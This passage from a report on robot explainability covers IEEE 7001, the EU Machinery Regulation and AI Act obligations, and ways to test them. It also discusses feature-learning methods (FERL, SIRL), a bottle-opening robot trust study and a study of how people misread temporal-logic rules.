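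IEEE 7001 is the voluntary transparency standard that Winfield, Booth and colleagues described in draft. It has a separate scale for each group of people, from level 0 (no transparency) to level 5, so a robot can score well for safety certifiers and badly for its users. Buyers can use the scales to specify how much transparency a robot should have, and assessors can use them to judge an existing robot.

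For users, the lower levels cover documentation and training material. At level 3, the user must be able to ask what the robot has just done and get a brief, immediate explanation. At level 4, the user must also be able to ask what the robot would do in a given situation. At level 5, the robot explains itself continuously and adapts the explanation to the user.

Suppose the arm carrying the mug swings to the right, and the person at the desk presses a button marked "Why?" The arm replies, "I went around the laptop." To check for level 3, an assessor could press the button after several different movements and see whether the arm promptly gives a short answer about the latest one.

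The arm could pass this check with a false answer, just as the car with the dashboard light could give a pedestrian as its reason for braking. To detect this, the assessor would have to remove the laptop and see whether the arm still swings right. Level 4 makes false answers easier to catch, because the user can ask what the arm would do without the laptop, then remove it and watch. Level 4 also covers questions about what happens when something goes wrong, the kind that Wachowiak and colleagues' participants rated most important.

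### What the EU Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's binding Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Its Annex III sets out the essential health and safety requirements for machines sold in the EU, including most industrial robots. The regulation would not have covered a car like the one in Tempe, because road vehicles have their own approval rules.

The requirement to explain appears among the ergonomic principles, which are meant to reduce operators' discomfort, fatigue and stress. It applies to machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy. Where relevant, manufacturers must adapt such a machine to communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand, for example "what it is going to do and why." This requires an account, in words or some other form, but doesn't require the machine's learned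 representation to be readable. It also doesn't require an explanation of actions the machine has already taken.

Operators include the people who install, run, adjust, clean and repair the machine. A visitor who walks into the danger zone is an "exposed person" under the regulation, which doesn't require the machine to provide them with any explanation. Under the same list of principles, manufacturers should avoid monitoring that requires lengthy concentration. The safety driver's job in Tempe consisted almost entirely of such monitoring.

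This principle requires the stated reason to be comprehensible, but not to be the real one. Another part of Annex III explicitly requires accuracy, though not about why the machine moves. Someone who remotely supervises an autonomous mobile machine must receive "a complete and accurate view" of its operation, movement and safe positioning, with alerts about present or impending dangers.

Annex III also requires two logs. If a self-evolving machine uses software to perform a safety function, the manufacturer must make it possible to record data on "the safety related decision-making process" and keep the data for a year. For control systems in general, a second log must preserve the versions of safety software and data about interventions for five years. The second log could matter a great deal for an end-to-end robot, because investigators can rerun its network only if they know which version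 was installed and somebody has kept a copy.

The recording rule has some large gaps:

- The data serve only to show a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies with Annex III. This provision by itself gives nothing to an injured worker or to an investigator from outside the authority.
- It covers only software that performs a safety function. If a learned network chooses the arm's movements while a separate system stops the arm when someone comes close, a manufacturer could argue that only the stopping system has to keep records.
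- It doesn't define what data on a decision-making process are. A list of tracked objects would surely qualify. It is less clear whether a file of unlabelled activations would.

It is also unclear which robots count as self-evolving. Many learned policies don't change after sale because the manufacturer freezes the network after training. Cristal Standards (2025), in an unofficial reading, argues that the term still covers these robots, since the network evolved during training and its unpredictability shows up in operation. But the regulation also requires manufacturers to assess risks from the "intended evolution" of such behaviour over the machine's life, which suggests a machine that changes after sale. If the term covers only those machines, a robot with a frozen network would be exempt from both the duty to communicate its reasons and the one-year record.

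The requirements are mandatory, but Annex III also makes an allowance for cases where the state of the art prevents a manufacturer from meeting all their objectives. The machine must then come as close to those objectives as possible. The maker of an end-to-end robot could plausibly argue that nobody yet knows how to produce a dependable explanation of why the robot acted as it did.

### What is left of the AI Act for robots

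The EU's AI Act, in the version adopted in 2024, sets broader transparency duties for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 13 requires these systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately, with the help of instructions. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output, and override or stop it. Neither article requires the system's learned representation to be readable.

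Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation, in words, of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to systems used for listed sensitive purposes, such as recruitment and credit scoring, so it is unlikely to cover a robot arm that hit someone.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the "AI Omnibus," changed when the rules apply and how they treat machinery. Articles 13 and 14 were due to apply from 2 August 2026. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems on the list of sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems that are products, or safety components of products, under other EU safety laws. The postponement doesn't mention the chapter containing Article 86, which gives the right to an explanation. But the Omnibus also postponed the rules that classify a system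 as high-risk, so this right probably has little practical effect until those rules apply.

Only a few provisions of the AI Act still apply directly to high-risk systems in machines, and Articles 13, 14 and 86 aren't among them. Instead, the European Commission has to add the relevant requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation, and those additions should apply by 2 August 2028. They are to reflect the part of the AI Act that contains Articles 13 and 14, along with its rules on quality management, keeping logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents, but they don't have to reflect Article 86.

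According to *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) by EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows European rules on occupational risks, the aim was to reorganise manufacturers' duties, not remove them, but the result will depend on what the Commission writes. From January 2027 until the Commission's fuller rules on interpretation and oversight apply, a robot maker has to meet the requirements already in Annex III, including that the robot communicate "what it is going to do and why."

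### Robot safety standards

The standards robot makers have long used are mostly about physical safety. ISO 13482, published in 2014, applies to personal care robots such as mobile servants. According to *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020), the hazards it covers include incorrect autonomous decisions and people's lack of awareness of the robot. But a manufacturer can address these by limiting the robot's speed or adding a warning sound, without the robot explaining its decisions.

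ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, mostly covers physical safety, including speed, contact force, stopping and access to the robot's workspace. ISO has also been developing ISO 25785-1 for robots that have to balance actively, as many humanoids do. These robots pose a new hazard because cutting the power can make them fall on someone. Physical safety matters more than explanation when a 70 kg robot is falling, but a robot could meet these physical requirements while its operators had no idea what it would do next.

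### How someone could test compliance

*On the relationship between Benchmarking, Standards and Certification in Robotics and AI* (2023) distinguishes standards that specify requirements from standards that set out a definitive test procedure. The rules on explanation all specify requirements. None includes a detailed procedure for testing whether an explanation is true or whether people understood it, so the tests in this table are suggestions.

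| Rule | What it demands | A possible test |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE 7001, level 3 for users | A short account on request | Remove the cause that the robot names and see whether it behaves differently |
| Machinery Regulation, planned actions | An account before the robot acts | Pause the robot after its message and ask operators what it will do next |
| Machinery Regulation, safety decisions | A log | Stage a near miss and ask outside engineers to reconstruct it from the log alone |
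| Machinery Regulation, remote supervision | Live information and alerts | Create hazards and measure how soon the supervisor notices them |
| AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | Instructions, interpretable output and a way to intervene | Mix wrong outputs with right ones and count how many the users catch |
| AI Act, Article 86 | An account in words, after a decision | Change the factors it names and see whether the system's output changes |

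The staged near miss is probably the best of these for an investigator's purposes. With this test, the engineers in Tempe would have had to work out from the log that the software discarded an object's history whenever its class changed. The test can be run on any robot, with or without named features, so it doesn't require a particular design. An end-to-end robot could pass if its maker supplied the network and good tools for rerunning it on altered recordings, while a robot with a list of objects could fail if the list omitted whatever made the arm move.

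A European Parliament summary lists self-evolving safety components that use machine learning among the products that a third party must assess. But EUROGIP notes that no harmonised standards on AI exist yet under the Machinery Regulation. Until they do, manufacturers may rely on standards developed for the AI Act where these cover the same requirements.

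## Teaching a robot one named feature at a time

Uber's engineers had to rewrite their software before the car could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk. In contrast, Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL) lets a user teach a robot arm a missing feature by guiding the arm through a few short movements. *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2020) introduced the method for a robot that already has some features, and *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022), by the same team, extended it to a robot that starts with none.

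### From a push to a new feature

Suppose the arm's representation has two features, the mug's tilt and its height above the desk. The arm carries the mug over the laptop, and the person pushes the arm sideways.

The robot checks whether its features can explain the push. It works out how much the push changed the tilt and the height along its path, then finds the smallest push that would have produced the same changes. If the person pushed much harder than that, they probably cared about something else:

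confidence ∝ 1 / (actual push² − smallest sufficient push²)

Suppose the person pushes the arm almost entirely sideways with a strength of 5, and a downward push of 1 would have changed its height just as much. The difference between the squared strengths is 25 − 1 = 24. If the person had pushed almost straight down with the same strength, and 4.9 would have been enough, the difference would be about 1 and the robot's confidence about 24 times higher. When confidence falls below a threshold, the arm stops and asks the person to teach it a feature.

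The person responds with feature traces, which are movements from a position where the feature is strong to one where it is weak. For the laptop, the person moves the gripper outwards from directly above it until the distance feels comfortable, then repeats this in other directions and from other heights. The person has to give a number, as a rough percentage, only when a trace has to start or end partway.

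Each trace implies an ordering, because every position should have more of the feature than the positions after it. A trace of 31 positions, the average in the 2022 paper, contains 31 × 30 ÷ 2 = 465 ordered pairs. (The 2020 paper gives an average of 39.) So ten traces give the robot over 4,000 comparisons. It uses them to train a small network, with two layers of 64 units, that takes in the positions of the arm's joints and the nearby objects and outputs a single number, φ. The network's output for two positions A and B implies a probability:

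P(A has more of the feature than B) = e^φ(A) ÷ (e^φ(A) + e^φ(B))

Training minimises −log of the probability that the network assigns to the correct order. If A comes earlier in the trace and the network outputs 2 for A and 0 for B, that probability is 88% and the penalty is 0.13. If it outputs 0 for A and 2 for B, the penalty is 2.13. With ordering alone, the outputs could run from 10 down to 8 on one trace and from 3 down to 0 on another, so training also pulls the outputs at the start of every trace towards one value and those at the end towards another.

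The robot then adds the new feature to its reward:

reward = − (w₁ × tilt) − (w₂ × height) − (w₃ × closeness to the laptop)

The new weight starts at 0. The robot goes back to the push it couldn't explain and adjusts the weight:

new w₃ = old w₃ + step size × (closeness along the planned path − closeness along the pushed path)

If closeness adds up to 12 along the planned path and 4 along the pushed one, and the step size is 0.5, w₃ becomes 4. The arm plans a new path with this weight and goes around the laptop.

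### Where the explanation comes from

The FERL papers don't include a component that produces sentences, but the weighted sum contains the information such a component would need. With w₃ at 4, going around the laptop improves the closeness term by 4 × (12 − 4) = 32 points. If the detour worsens the height term by 5 points, the arm could truthfully report, "I kept away from the laptop."

This explanation is more dependable than the translated labels in Bobu and colleagues' formal proposal, because those labels could describe a feature that the arm never used. Here the weight w₃ shows how much the feature counts when the arm chooses a path. An engineer can set it to zero, plan the path again and see whether the detour disappears.

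However, the person supplies the name "laptop", and the network that computes the feature, though small, has internal numbers as unreadable as any other network's. If the laptop sat in the same place during every trace, the network may have learned closeness to that part of the desk instead. The feature would still be labelled "laptop", and nobody would notice the mistake until somebody moved the laptop. Bobu and colleagues therefore taught one version of the feature with the laptop in several places, then tested it with the laptop in a new place. They collected 40 traces for this version, compared with 20 for the ordinary laptop feature.

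The network could also learn accidental patterns in the arm's measurements. A full description of the arm and the objects took 97 numbers, many of them redundant, and networks trained on all of them often learned features that failed in new positions. The researchers cut the description to 36 numbers, and for their main results gave each network only positions or only orientations. When an automatic procedure chose between the two, it was correct about 85% of the time. As with the masked dashboard, the robot learned better from less information, but someone had to know what to remove. The researchers also gave the arm the objects' positions directly, so the results don't show that FERL would work from camera images.

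### Twelve people teach an arm

The researchers taught the real arm six features and compared each learned feature with the correct one at 10,000 arm positions, many of them far from the traces. Four traces were enough to teach height above the table or distance from the laptop. A feature that discouraged the arm from passing between two objects needed more, and even then the network learned only its general shape.

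Twelve people who didn't know the method then tried it. Because of the pandemic, they used a cursor to drag a simulated arm. They watched an instruction video, read a manual and practised on one feature for ten minutes. Each person then gave ten traces for each of three other features: height above the table, distance from the laptop, and distance from a person, which mattered more in front of the person than at their side.

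The participants' features were much closer to expert quality than to the output of an untrained network. The difference between participants and experts was not statistically significant (p = 0.096), but a study of twelve people is weak evidence that the two groups taught equally well. Several participants blamed the simulator for their difficulties, and one wrote that "with manual control of the arm it would have been a lot easier." All twelve had technical backgrounds, and eleven were men. The researchers told participants which features to teach, whereas someone at home would have to work out for themselves why a movement bothered them.

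Participants could also see what the robot had learned. After the practice task, they saw a three-dimensional picture of the positions the arm could reach, coloured by the value the network gave to each. If the robot had learned a laptop feature well, the values were highest above the laptop and lower further out. A researcher explained what had gone right and wrong, and nobody took up the offer of another practice round. In the main task, participants saw the pictures only after teaching all three features.

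After seeing the pictures, participants tended to agree that the robot had learned the right thing. Those who had taught all three features better than average were already more confident before they saw the pictures, so people seem to have had some sense of how well they had taught. This is encouraging, but agreeing with a picture is easier than predicting what a robot will do, and the researchers didn't ask participants to predict the arm's next path or pick out a badly learned feature. People who have just spent time teaching a robot may also want to believe that it worked. Bobu and colleagues suggest letting the person accept or reject each new feature after seeing the picture or some of the movements it leads to. The pictures would probably be more useful, since behaviour rarely reveals why a robot failed, as Bobu and colleagues note in their review.

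### Named features against raw observations

The researchers compared FERL with a method that learns the whole reward from demonstrations. That method's network turns raw positions into a score and uses no named features except any the robot already has. The table shows how closely each method's learned reward matched the correct one.

| Who taught the features | What the robot had to learn | Result against demonstrations alone |
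|---|---|---|
| Experts, on the real arm | One missing feature | Lower error with any amount of data |
| Novices, in the simulator | One missing feature | Lower error |
| Experts, on the real arm | One, two or three features, starting from none | Lower error overall, though the arm moved no better when only height mattered |
| Novices, in the simulator | One, two or three features, starting from none | No reliable advantage |

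When one feature was missing, FERL also improved steadily with more traces, while the other method did not improve steadily with more demonstrations. The networks trained on demonstrations learned roughly where the laptop was, but not how to balance distance from it against height.

The comparison was somewhat unfair to the novices. Experts gave the demonstrations on the real arm, while the novices taught their features with a cursor. But experts also supplied the corrections and demonstrations that set the weights on the novices' features, so no novice taught a complete reward. The novices' results probably depended on how many features the robot had to combine. One noisy feature still helped alongside two good ones, but when every feature was noisy, the robot had no reliable one to use.

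In their review, Bobu and colleagues used these experiments to conclude that taught features cut the alignment error to a third, unless the features were noisy. In the review's replotted results, features that experts taught in the simulator also lost some of their advantage, which suggests that the cursor caused part of this loss.

The experiments compared the learned reward with the correct reward, so the "third" reflects how accurately the arm scored situations, not whether anyone could read its features. An unreadable network with equally accurate scores would have done just as well.

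### The cost in teaching time

For the task with three features, the demonstration method received up to 30 demonstrations averaging 64 recorded positions each, or about 1,900 positions in all. FERL received up to 30 traces and three demonstrations, about 1,100 positions. FERL learned a more accurate reward from less recorded movement, at least with expert teachers.

The papers don't give this time in minutes. If a trace took 20 seconds, including the time to position the arm, one feature would take a little over three minutes and fifty features almost three hours. Few people would want to do that in one sitting, but a household could spread it over months. The person also has to think of varied traces, since ten copies of the same movement teach the robot hardly more than one. Some features don't suit the method. Bobu and colleagues mention comfort, which people may not know how to demonstrate,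 and strict limits, which don't change gradually along a movement.

### When the robot doesn't know what it is missing

In FERL, the robot can ask for missing features, which addresses the objection that nobody can list every feature in advance. This relies on a method from *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020). Earlier methods allowed for uncertainty about which of the robot's possible rewards was correct, but assumed that one of them was. With the 2020 method, the robot also estimates how well any of them explains what the person did. The paper shows this on a robot arm, using both demonstrations and pushes.

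A careless push can still look like a deliberate one. An elbow that knocks the arm sideways with a strength of 5 produces the same difference of 24. A higher threshold would make the arm stop for more accidents, and a lower one would make it misread more genuine corrections. More corrections would help separate accidental pushes from deliberate ones, but the arm often has to decide after one or two.

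Bobu and Peng describe another failure, in which the robot has the right feature but learned it badly. If every laptop trace went to the left, the arm may be unable to explain a push to the right and may ask for a new feature when it needs more traces for the old one. The person could end up with two features called "laptop," each with its own weight, which would make the explanations harder to follow. A robot can also make the opposite mistake, like the arm that explained a push by the distance to the edge of the desk and so never asked for a new feature.

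Detection also requires somebody to intervene. If the person is in another room, the robot may spill liquid on a laptop before anyone notices that it lacks a laptop feature. The robot must also be able to stop and wait for a lesson, which an arm on a desk can usually do but a car at 45 mph can't. We can't tell from the FERL experiments how often these problems would arise, because the researchers chose the missing feature themselves and mainly measured how well the robot learned it.

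### Asking which movements look alike

FERL also requires people to separate what they care about into single features. *SIRL* (Bobu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses an easier task, in which the robot shows three movements and the person picks the two most alike. Two movements may follow quite different routes and still seem alike because both keep the mug low and away from the laptop.

The robot uses the answers to train an embedding, with this penalty for each one:

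penalty = max(0, distance between the matching pair − distance to the odd one out + margin)

Distances here are squared distances in the embedding. If the matching pair is 2 apart and the margin is 1, an odd one out that is 5 away gives a penalty of max(0, 2 − 5 + 1) = 0. If the odd one out is only 1 away, the penalty is 2, and training moves it further away. The procedure applies the penalty twice, once using the distance from each member of the pair to the odd one out.

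The resulting numbers have no names, and collecting more answers wouldn't name them. The penalty depends only on distances between movements, so rotating the whole embedding would leave it unchanged, even though every entry would then mix height and laptop distance. To recover named features, someone has to label movements with feature values and fit a translation, as in the alignment formula. Without that work, the robot can still explain itself by showing a person the movement its embedding places closest to the one it is about to make. The person can then judge whether the comparison makes sense.

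Bobu, Liu and colleagues first tested SIRL with simulated people who cared about four features of a robot arm's movements. They compared it with an unsupervised embedding, which a network learned by compressing and reconstructing movements. After 1,000 answers, the SIRL embedding was better than the unsupervised one for recovering the four features and predicting which movements a simulated person would prefer. After only 100 answers, it predicted preferences no better than chance. Starting SIRL's training from the unsupervised embedding improved the results in a simple grid world but worsened them for the arm.

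Some embeddings trained on simulated people's preferences did worse than an untrained network with random weights. The researchers think these embeddings had picked up patterns that happened to fit the training preferences. As with FERL's noisy features, poor structure removed the benefit of having structure.

Ten people, most with technical backgrounds, then answered 100 similarity questions each. An embedding trained on all their answers recovered the two relevant features about twice as well as an untrained network and predicted preferences better. An embedding trained without one person's answers worked about as well for that person, so a new user might benefit without answering any similarity questions. But the improvement was much smaller than in simulation. The researchers also didn't compare the embedding with an unsupervised one in this study, so the evidence that SIRL beats unsupervised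 embeddings comes only from simulated people.

Some participants also struggled with the questions when one pair of movements matched in height and another in distance from the laptop, and some changed their judgements when they rotated the view. Learning about two features took 1,000 answers, while a FERL user gives ten traces for each feature. The studies used different measures, so these numbers don't show which method is more efficient, but easier questions don't necessarily reduce the total work.

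### Keeping the names with less teaching

Several methods reduce the work while keeping the features named. The robot could choose where new traces start by training several networks on the traces so far and asking for a new one where their outputs differ most. The review by Bobu and colleagues also describes a method in which a person still decides what a feature means but labels only a few examples, using simplified object shapes. The method learns the feature from those labels, then uses the result to label many more examples in a simulator.

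Language can help when researchers already know which dimensions matter. Bobu and Peng describe a robot that learns to move expressively by placing words such as "happy" or "sad" on three scales from psychology: how pleasant an emotion is, how intense it is, and how much control it conveys. The scales keep their names, and each piece of feedback helps the robot with all emotions, including ones that fall between those it has learned. But this works because psychologists had already studied how people represent emotions, and no similar list of scales exists for everything people care about on a desk.

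A language model could plausibly suggest "distance to the laptop" as a feature before anyone pushes the arm. That would help with features people forget to mention, but the phrase doesn't specify how far from the laptop the arm should stay. In FERL, the person shows this by ending each trace where the distance feels comfortable. People would also need to check a suggested feature the same way as a taught one, by moving the laptop and seeing whether the arm's detour moves with it.

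## A bottle-opening robot with two kinds of explanation

The features in FERL describe where an arm should and shouldn't go. Opening a child-proof medicine bottle depends more on the order of the steps and on how the hand presses at each one. In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) built a robot that learned the two as separate representations. They measured how much each one helped the robot open bottles. Then they showed people displays of each and measured whether these increased trust and helped people predict the robot's next action.

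### Learning from people who wore a glove

Opening a medicine bottle can depend on force that is hard to see on video, because a hand resting on the cap looks much like a hand pushing it down. The demonstrators therefore wore a glove with 26 force sensors on the palm and fingers and 15 motion sensors that tracked the fingers' positions. *Supplementary Materials for A tale of two explanations* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2019) lists 64 demonstrations: 29 with an ordinary bottle, 23 with a push-and-twist cap, and 12 with a pinch-and-twist cap. The researchers divided the recordings into actions and labelled each one.

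The robot learned the order of the steps as an action grammar, which works like the grammar of a language but with actions instead of words. Some of its rules put parts in order, and others offer alternatives with probabilities. A very small grammar for medicine bottles might be:

- open the bottle = grasp, unlock, twist, pull
- unlock = push (60%) or pinch (40%)

This grammar allows two sequences and gives every other sequence a probability of zero. The robot's real grammar was larger and included letting go of the cap and grasping it again. To learn it, the robot searched for a grammar with a high score:

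score ∝ e^(−α × size of the grammar) × P(demonstration 1) × P(demonstration 2) × …

Each P is the probability the grammar assigns to one demonstrated sequence, and α sets the penalty for size. Without the penalty, the best grammar could be a list of all the demonstrations.

The other representation handles touch. One network compresses 80 measurements of the human hand into eight numbers. The robot's gripper supplies only four measurements, its position and three forces, so a second network translates these into the same eight numbers. A third network takes the eight numbers and the current action and gives a probability for each possible next action. The eight numbers have no names. This model also has no record of earlier actions, so it can't take into account whether the robot has already twisted the cap twice.

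### Push or pinch?

Suppose the robot has just grasped a cap that needs pinching. The robot multiplies the probability from the grammar by the probability from touch:

| Next action | Grammar | Touch | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 |
| Pinch | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| Twist | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Pull | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |

With the grammar alone, the robot would push more often than pinch. With touch added, it favours pinching over pushing by four to one. The grammar rules out twisting and pulling, even if touch strongly favours them.

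The probabilities come from a longer example in *Learning How and Why* (Edmonds, 2021) that combines six successive readings. In that example, "grasp, pinch, twist" has a final probability of 0.033, compared with 0.003 for the same sequence with a push. When working on a real bottle, the robot discards every sequence that doesn't start with the actions it has already carried out.

### How often the robot opened the bottle

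In the 2019 experiments, the robot tried to open five bottles 31 times each with the grammar alone, with touch alone and with both. The combination did best on every bottle, and its overall advantage over either part was statistically significant. The grammar alone and touch alone did about equally well overall (p = 0.72), but touch did better on the pinch-and-twist cap, where the robot had to feel what it was doing. The grammar did better on new bottles, because the order of the steps stayed much the same while the forces changed.

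*Feeling the Force* (Edmonds, Gao and colleagues, 2017) reported percentages for an earlier version of the system. The table counts every attempt that ended with an open bottle, even if the robot took unnecessary or wrong steps. Each percentage comes from only about 20 attempts.

| Bottle | Grammar alone | Touch alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, no lock | 65% | 22% | 78% |
| Familiar, push and twist | 39% | 35% | 83% |
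| Familiar, pinch and twist | 11% | 12% | 35% |
| New, push and twist once | 57% | 43% | 93% |
| New, push and twist at least twice | 30% | 17% | 61% |

The low score on the pinch-and-twist bottle shows how an engineer can use a readable representation. The robot feels nothing until it touches the cap, so the grammar determines the first action after the approach. The robot started with a pinch only about 15% of the time, because pinching was rare in the demonstrations, but it always opened the bottle when it did. An engineer can find that 15% in the grammar and see what to change, which would be much harder with eight unnamed numbers.

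The readable part also required the researchers to label the demonstrations and design each of the robot's actions by hand. The grammar can combine these actions in new orders, but it can't create new actions.

### What the participants saw

Edmonds and colleagues then divided 150 students into five groups of 30. Everyone watched the same two videos, in which the robot opened a bottle once and failed to open the same bottle once. One group saw only the videos. The others also saw one of these explanations:

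- Named steps: a panel that displayed the robot's sequence of actions as it happened.
- Forces: a picture of the gripper whose palm changed from green (no force) to red (strong force).
- Both panels together.
- A text summary after the video, for example that the robot succeeded "because I pushed on the cap three times and twisted the cap twice."

Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot's ability to open a medicine bottle. Finally, they watched a new, successful attempt on the same bottle without any explanation. The video stopped after each action, and they predicted the next one from eight options, so random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time.

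| Group | Average trust | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Video only | 71.7 | 48.1% |
| Named steps | 81.9 | 64.1% |
| Forces | 75.7 | 54.1% |
| Both panels | 82.6 | 64.4% |
| Text summary | 70.1 | 59.3% |

The groups that saw named steps, with or without forces, trusted the robot more than the video-only group and predicted its actions better. The group that saw forces without named steps did not differ significantly from the video-only group on either measure.

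### How strong is the main result?

Edmonds and colleagues conclude that the parts of a robot that best build trust are not necessarily the parts that contribute most to its performance. Touch was important for opening the hardest bottle, but people gained trust mainly from the named steps.

The numbers support a weaker version of this. Across all five bottles, neither representation clearly contributed more than the other. The forces group and the named-steps group didn't differ significantly in trust or prediction. The gap in trust was about 6 points, but with 30 people in each group, the true gap could plausibly be from about −3 to 15. For whole systems, performance and trust went together, since the robot did best with both representations and people gave the highest ratings when they saw both panels.

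The number of comparisons is also a problem. Five groups can be paired in ten ways, so some differences are likely to look significant by chance. A strict correction would require p-values below 0.005. The improvements in prediction with named steps (p = 0.004) and both panels (p = 0.002) would meet that threshold, but none of the differences in trust would, since the smallest p-value among them was 0.019. So the study gives better evidence that named steps help people predict the robot than that they make people trust it.

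### The problem with the force display

The grammar made the robot better at opening bottles, and seeing its steps helped people predict what the robot would do, so none of this is evidence against readable representations.

The force display is a more likely cause, because it showed the gripper's sensor measurements and not what the network computed from them. This is a bit like explaining the driving network by showing passengers its camera image. The network's output was much easier to read, because it gave probabilities for named actions. A panel showing "touch suggests pinching: 60%, pushing: 10%" would have been a fairer test of whether people can learn from a model of forces.

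The prediction test also favoured the named steps. Participants had to choose from actions such as "push" and "twist," the same terms used in the steps panel. People who had seen only colours had to work out which action went with which pattern. The researchers had excluded 13 of the original 163 students for failing a comprehension test on the force display, so the published results may make the display look easier to understand than it was.

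Edmonds and colleagues suggest that information about forces may be too tedious to inspire trust, but they limit this conclusion to the bottle task. A technician adjusting the gripper might well find a picture of the forces more useful than a list of steps.

However, the named steps leave out part of the cause. The panel can display "pinch" without showing that touch made the robot choose pinching over pushing. The robot opened fewer bottles without touch, so touch affected what it did. If the combined system controlled the robot in the videos, people who saw only the steps got an incomplete explanation. They still trusted the robot about as much as those who saw both panels, so their ratings did not reflect the missing information. Following the steps of one attempt is also a limited form of understanding, and people often misread formal rules when they have to work out what the rules allow.

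### Trust and prediction measure different things

The text summary is the clearest example of better prediction without more trust. People who read it predicted the robot's actions 11 percentage points better than the video-only group, although this difference wouldn't be statistically significant under the strict correction. They trusted the robot slightly less. UCLA Samueli's press release, *In Robots We Trust?*, says that the people who predicted accurately also trusted the robot most. That isn't true of the group averages, though it may be true of individuals.

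Edmonds and colleagues argue that explanations should accompany the robot's actions, because the steps panel raised trust and the summary didn't. But the summary also contained less detail, and the researchers wrote it from the robot's plan, so we can't tell how much of the difference in trust was due to timing. The two groups didn't differ significantly on prediction.

The researchers treat correct predictions as a second measure of trust, assuming that people trust a machine more when they can predict what it will do. But a person can be quite sure that a robot is about to drop a bottle without trusting it. The experiment couldn't show whether people could predict such failures, because the prediction test used only a successful attempt.

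It is also unclear whether the extra trust was warranted. All the groups watched the same robot succeed once and fail once, so the differences in trust came from the displays, not the robot's ability. The named steps may have given people good evidence of competence, or they may just have made the robot look more rational. Showing the same panel with a robot that fails more often would help distinguish between these explanations.

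Sanneman recommends pairing a trust scale with a measure of behaviour, such as whether people rely on the robot or follow its advice. For the bottle robot, this measure could have been whether participants let it continue or took over. Behaviour can also be a misleading measure of trust. *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots* describes a study in which people followed a robot's instructions partly because they were enthusiastic about taking part in an experiment.

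A later experiment separately varied whether a robot explained itself, how clearly its behaviour conveyed its intentions, and how predictable it was. *Measuring transparency in intelligent robots* reports that all three affected people's trust in the robot's performance. Explanations and clear intentions also affected moral trust, but predictability had no significant effect on it. The experiment found no sign that the effect of explanations on trust depended on how predictable the robot was. This is another reason not to substitute a trust rating for a prediction test, since an explanation can change the rating without making the robot easier to predict.

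A harder prediction test for the bottle robot would include failed attempts and a bottle that participants hadn't seen. Someone who understands the robot should predict that it will often start with the wrong action on the pinch-and-twist cap. Researchers could also ask for predictions before and after the explanation to see whether it corrects wrong expectations, which matters even more for the driver of a self-driving car.

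## Readable rules that people misread

People who watched the bottle-opening robot saw the steps its grammar produced, but nobody asked them to read the grammar. Researchers often assume people can read such rules because every symbol has a defined meaning. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, checked 25 papers that described temporal logic rules as interpretable. None of the papers included a test of whether other people could interpret the rules, so Siu and colleagues ran one. Another team tested decision trees on people who had to read them during a job.

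### A rule for the arm with the mug

Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing the order and timing of events. Signal temporal logic (STL) can also express measurements and time limits. An engineer can write an STL formula to specify what a robot must do, and some programs learn formulas from recorded behaviour. Here is one for the arm carrying the mug, with times in seconds and distances in centimetres:

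G[0,10] (distance to laptop > 30) ∧ F[0,10] (distance to coaster < 5)

G stands for "globally" and means the condition holds throughout the interval. F stands for "finally" and means the condition holds at some moment in the interval. The symbol ∧ means "and." In plain words, the mug stays more than 30 cm from the laptop for ten seconds and comes within 5 cm of the coaster at some moment during those ten seconds.

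Software can check whether a planned movement satisfies this formula, but a person still has to judge whether the formula guarantees what they want, and this one doesn't. It allows the arm to bring the mug to the coaster after four seconds and then carry it away again, or to hold the mug upside down the whole time. Neither movement appears in the formula, so the reader has to think of them. If the coaster is 20 cm from the laptop, no movement can satisfy both halves of the formula.

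### Would the blue team always win?

Siu and colleagues asked 62 people to make this kind of judgement about a grid-based game of capture the flag. The blue team had to avoid stationary red agents, reach a flag and bring it home. Participants saw a starting position and a specification, and chose one of three answers: every plan that satisfies the specification wins, some of those plans lose, or no plan can satisfy it.

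Each person judged 30 cases, each shown as the raw formula, an English version with each condition on its own line, or a decision tree. Most participants were volunteers from the general public, but the researchers also recruited from formal methods groups, whose members specify and verify systems mathematically. The researchers counted 13 of the 62 participants as familiar with formal methods. Everyone first learned the rules of the game and the notation, then answered practice questions with feedback. Participants earned money for each correct answer.

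On average, participants got 45% of the cases right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Half of the specifications were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%.

People were also right significantly more often than wrong when a specification was valid, but wrong more often than right when it allowed the blue team to lose. The second effect was larger (1.12 standard deviations, against 0.82). Siu and colleagues call this an affirmation bias and suggest that people may have stopped checking once they found one winning plan. Stopping there gives the right answer for a valid specification but the wrong one for a specification that also allows losing plans. This bias is a problem for safety checks, which are meant to catch rules that allow failure.

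Participants preferred the English version, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the whole problem. The length and nesting of the specifications had no significant effect either, though all were short compared with those most mobile robots would need.

People who knew formal methods scored somewhat better, but they were very confident in their answers, and about equally so whether right or wrong. The other participants were slightly more confident when they were right, though the difference was too small to be useful. The study had only 13 experts, so it could easily have missed a small difference in their confidence. Still, a manager probably couldn't use an expert's confidence to decide which judgements needed a second look.

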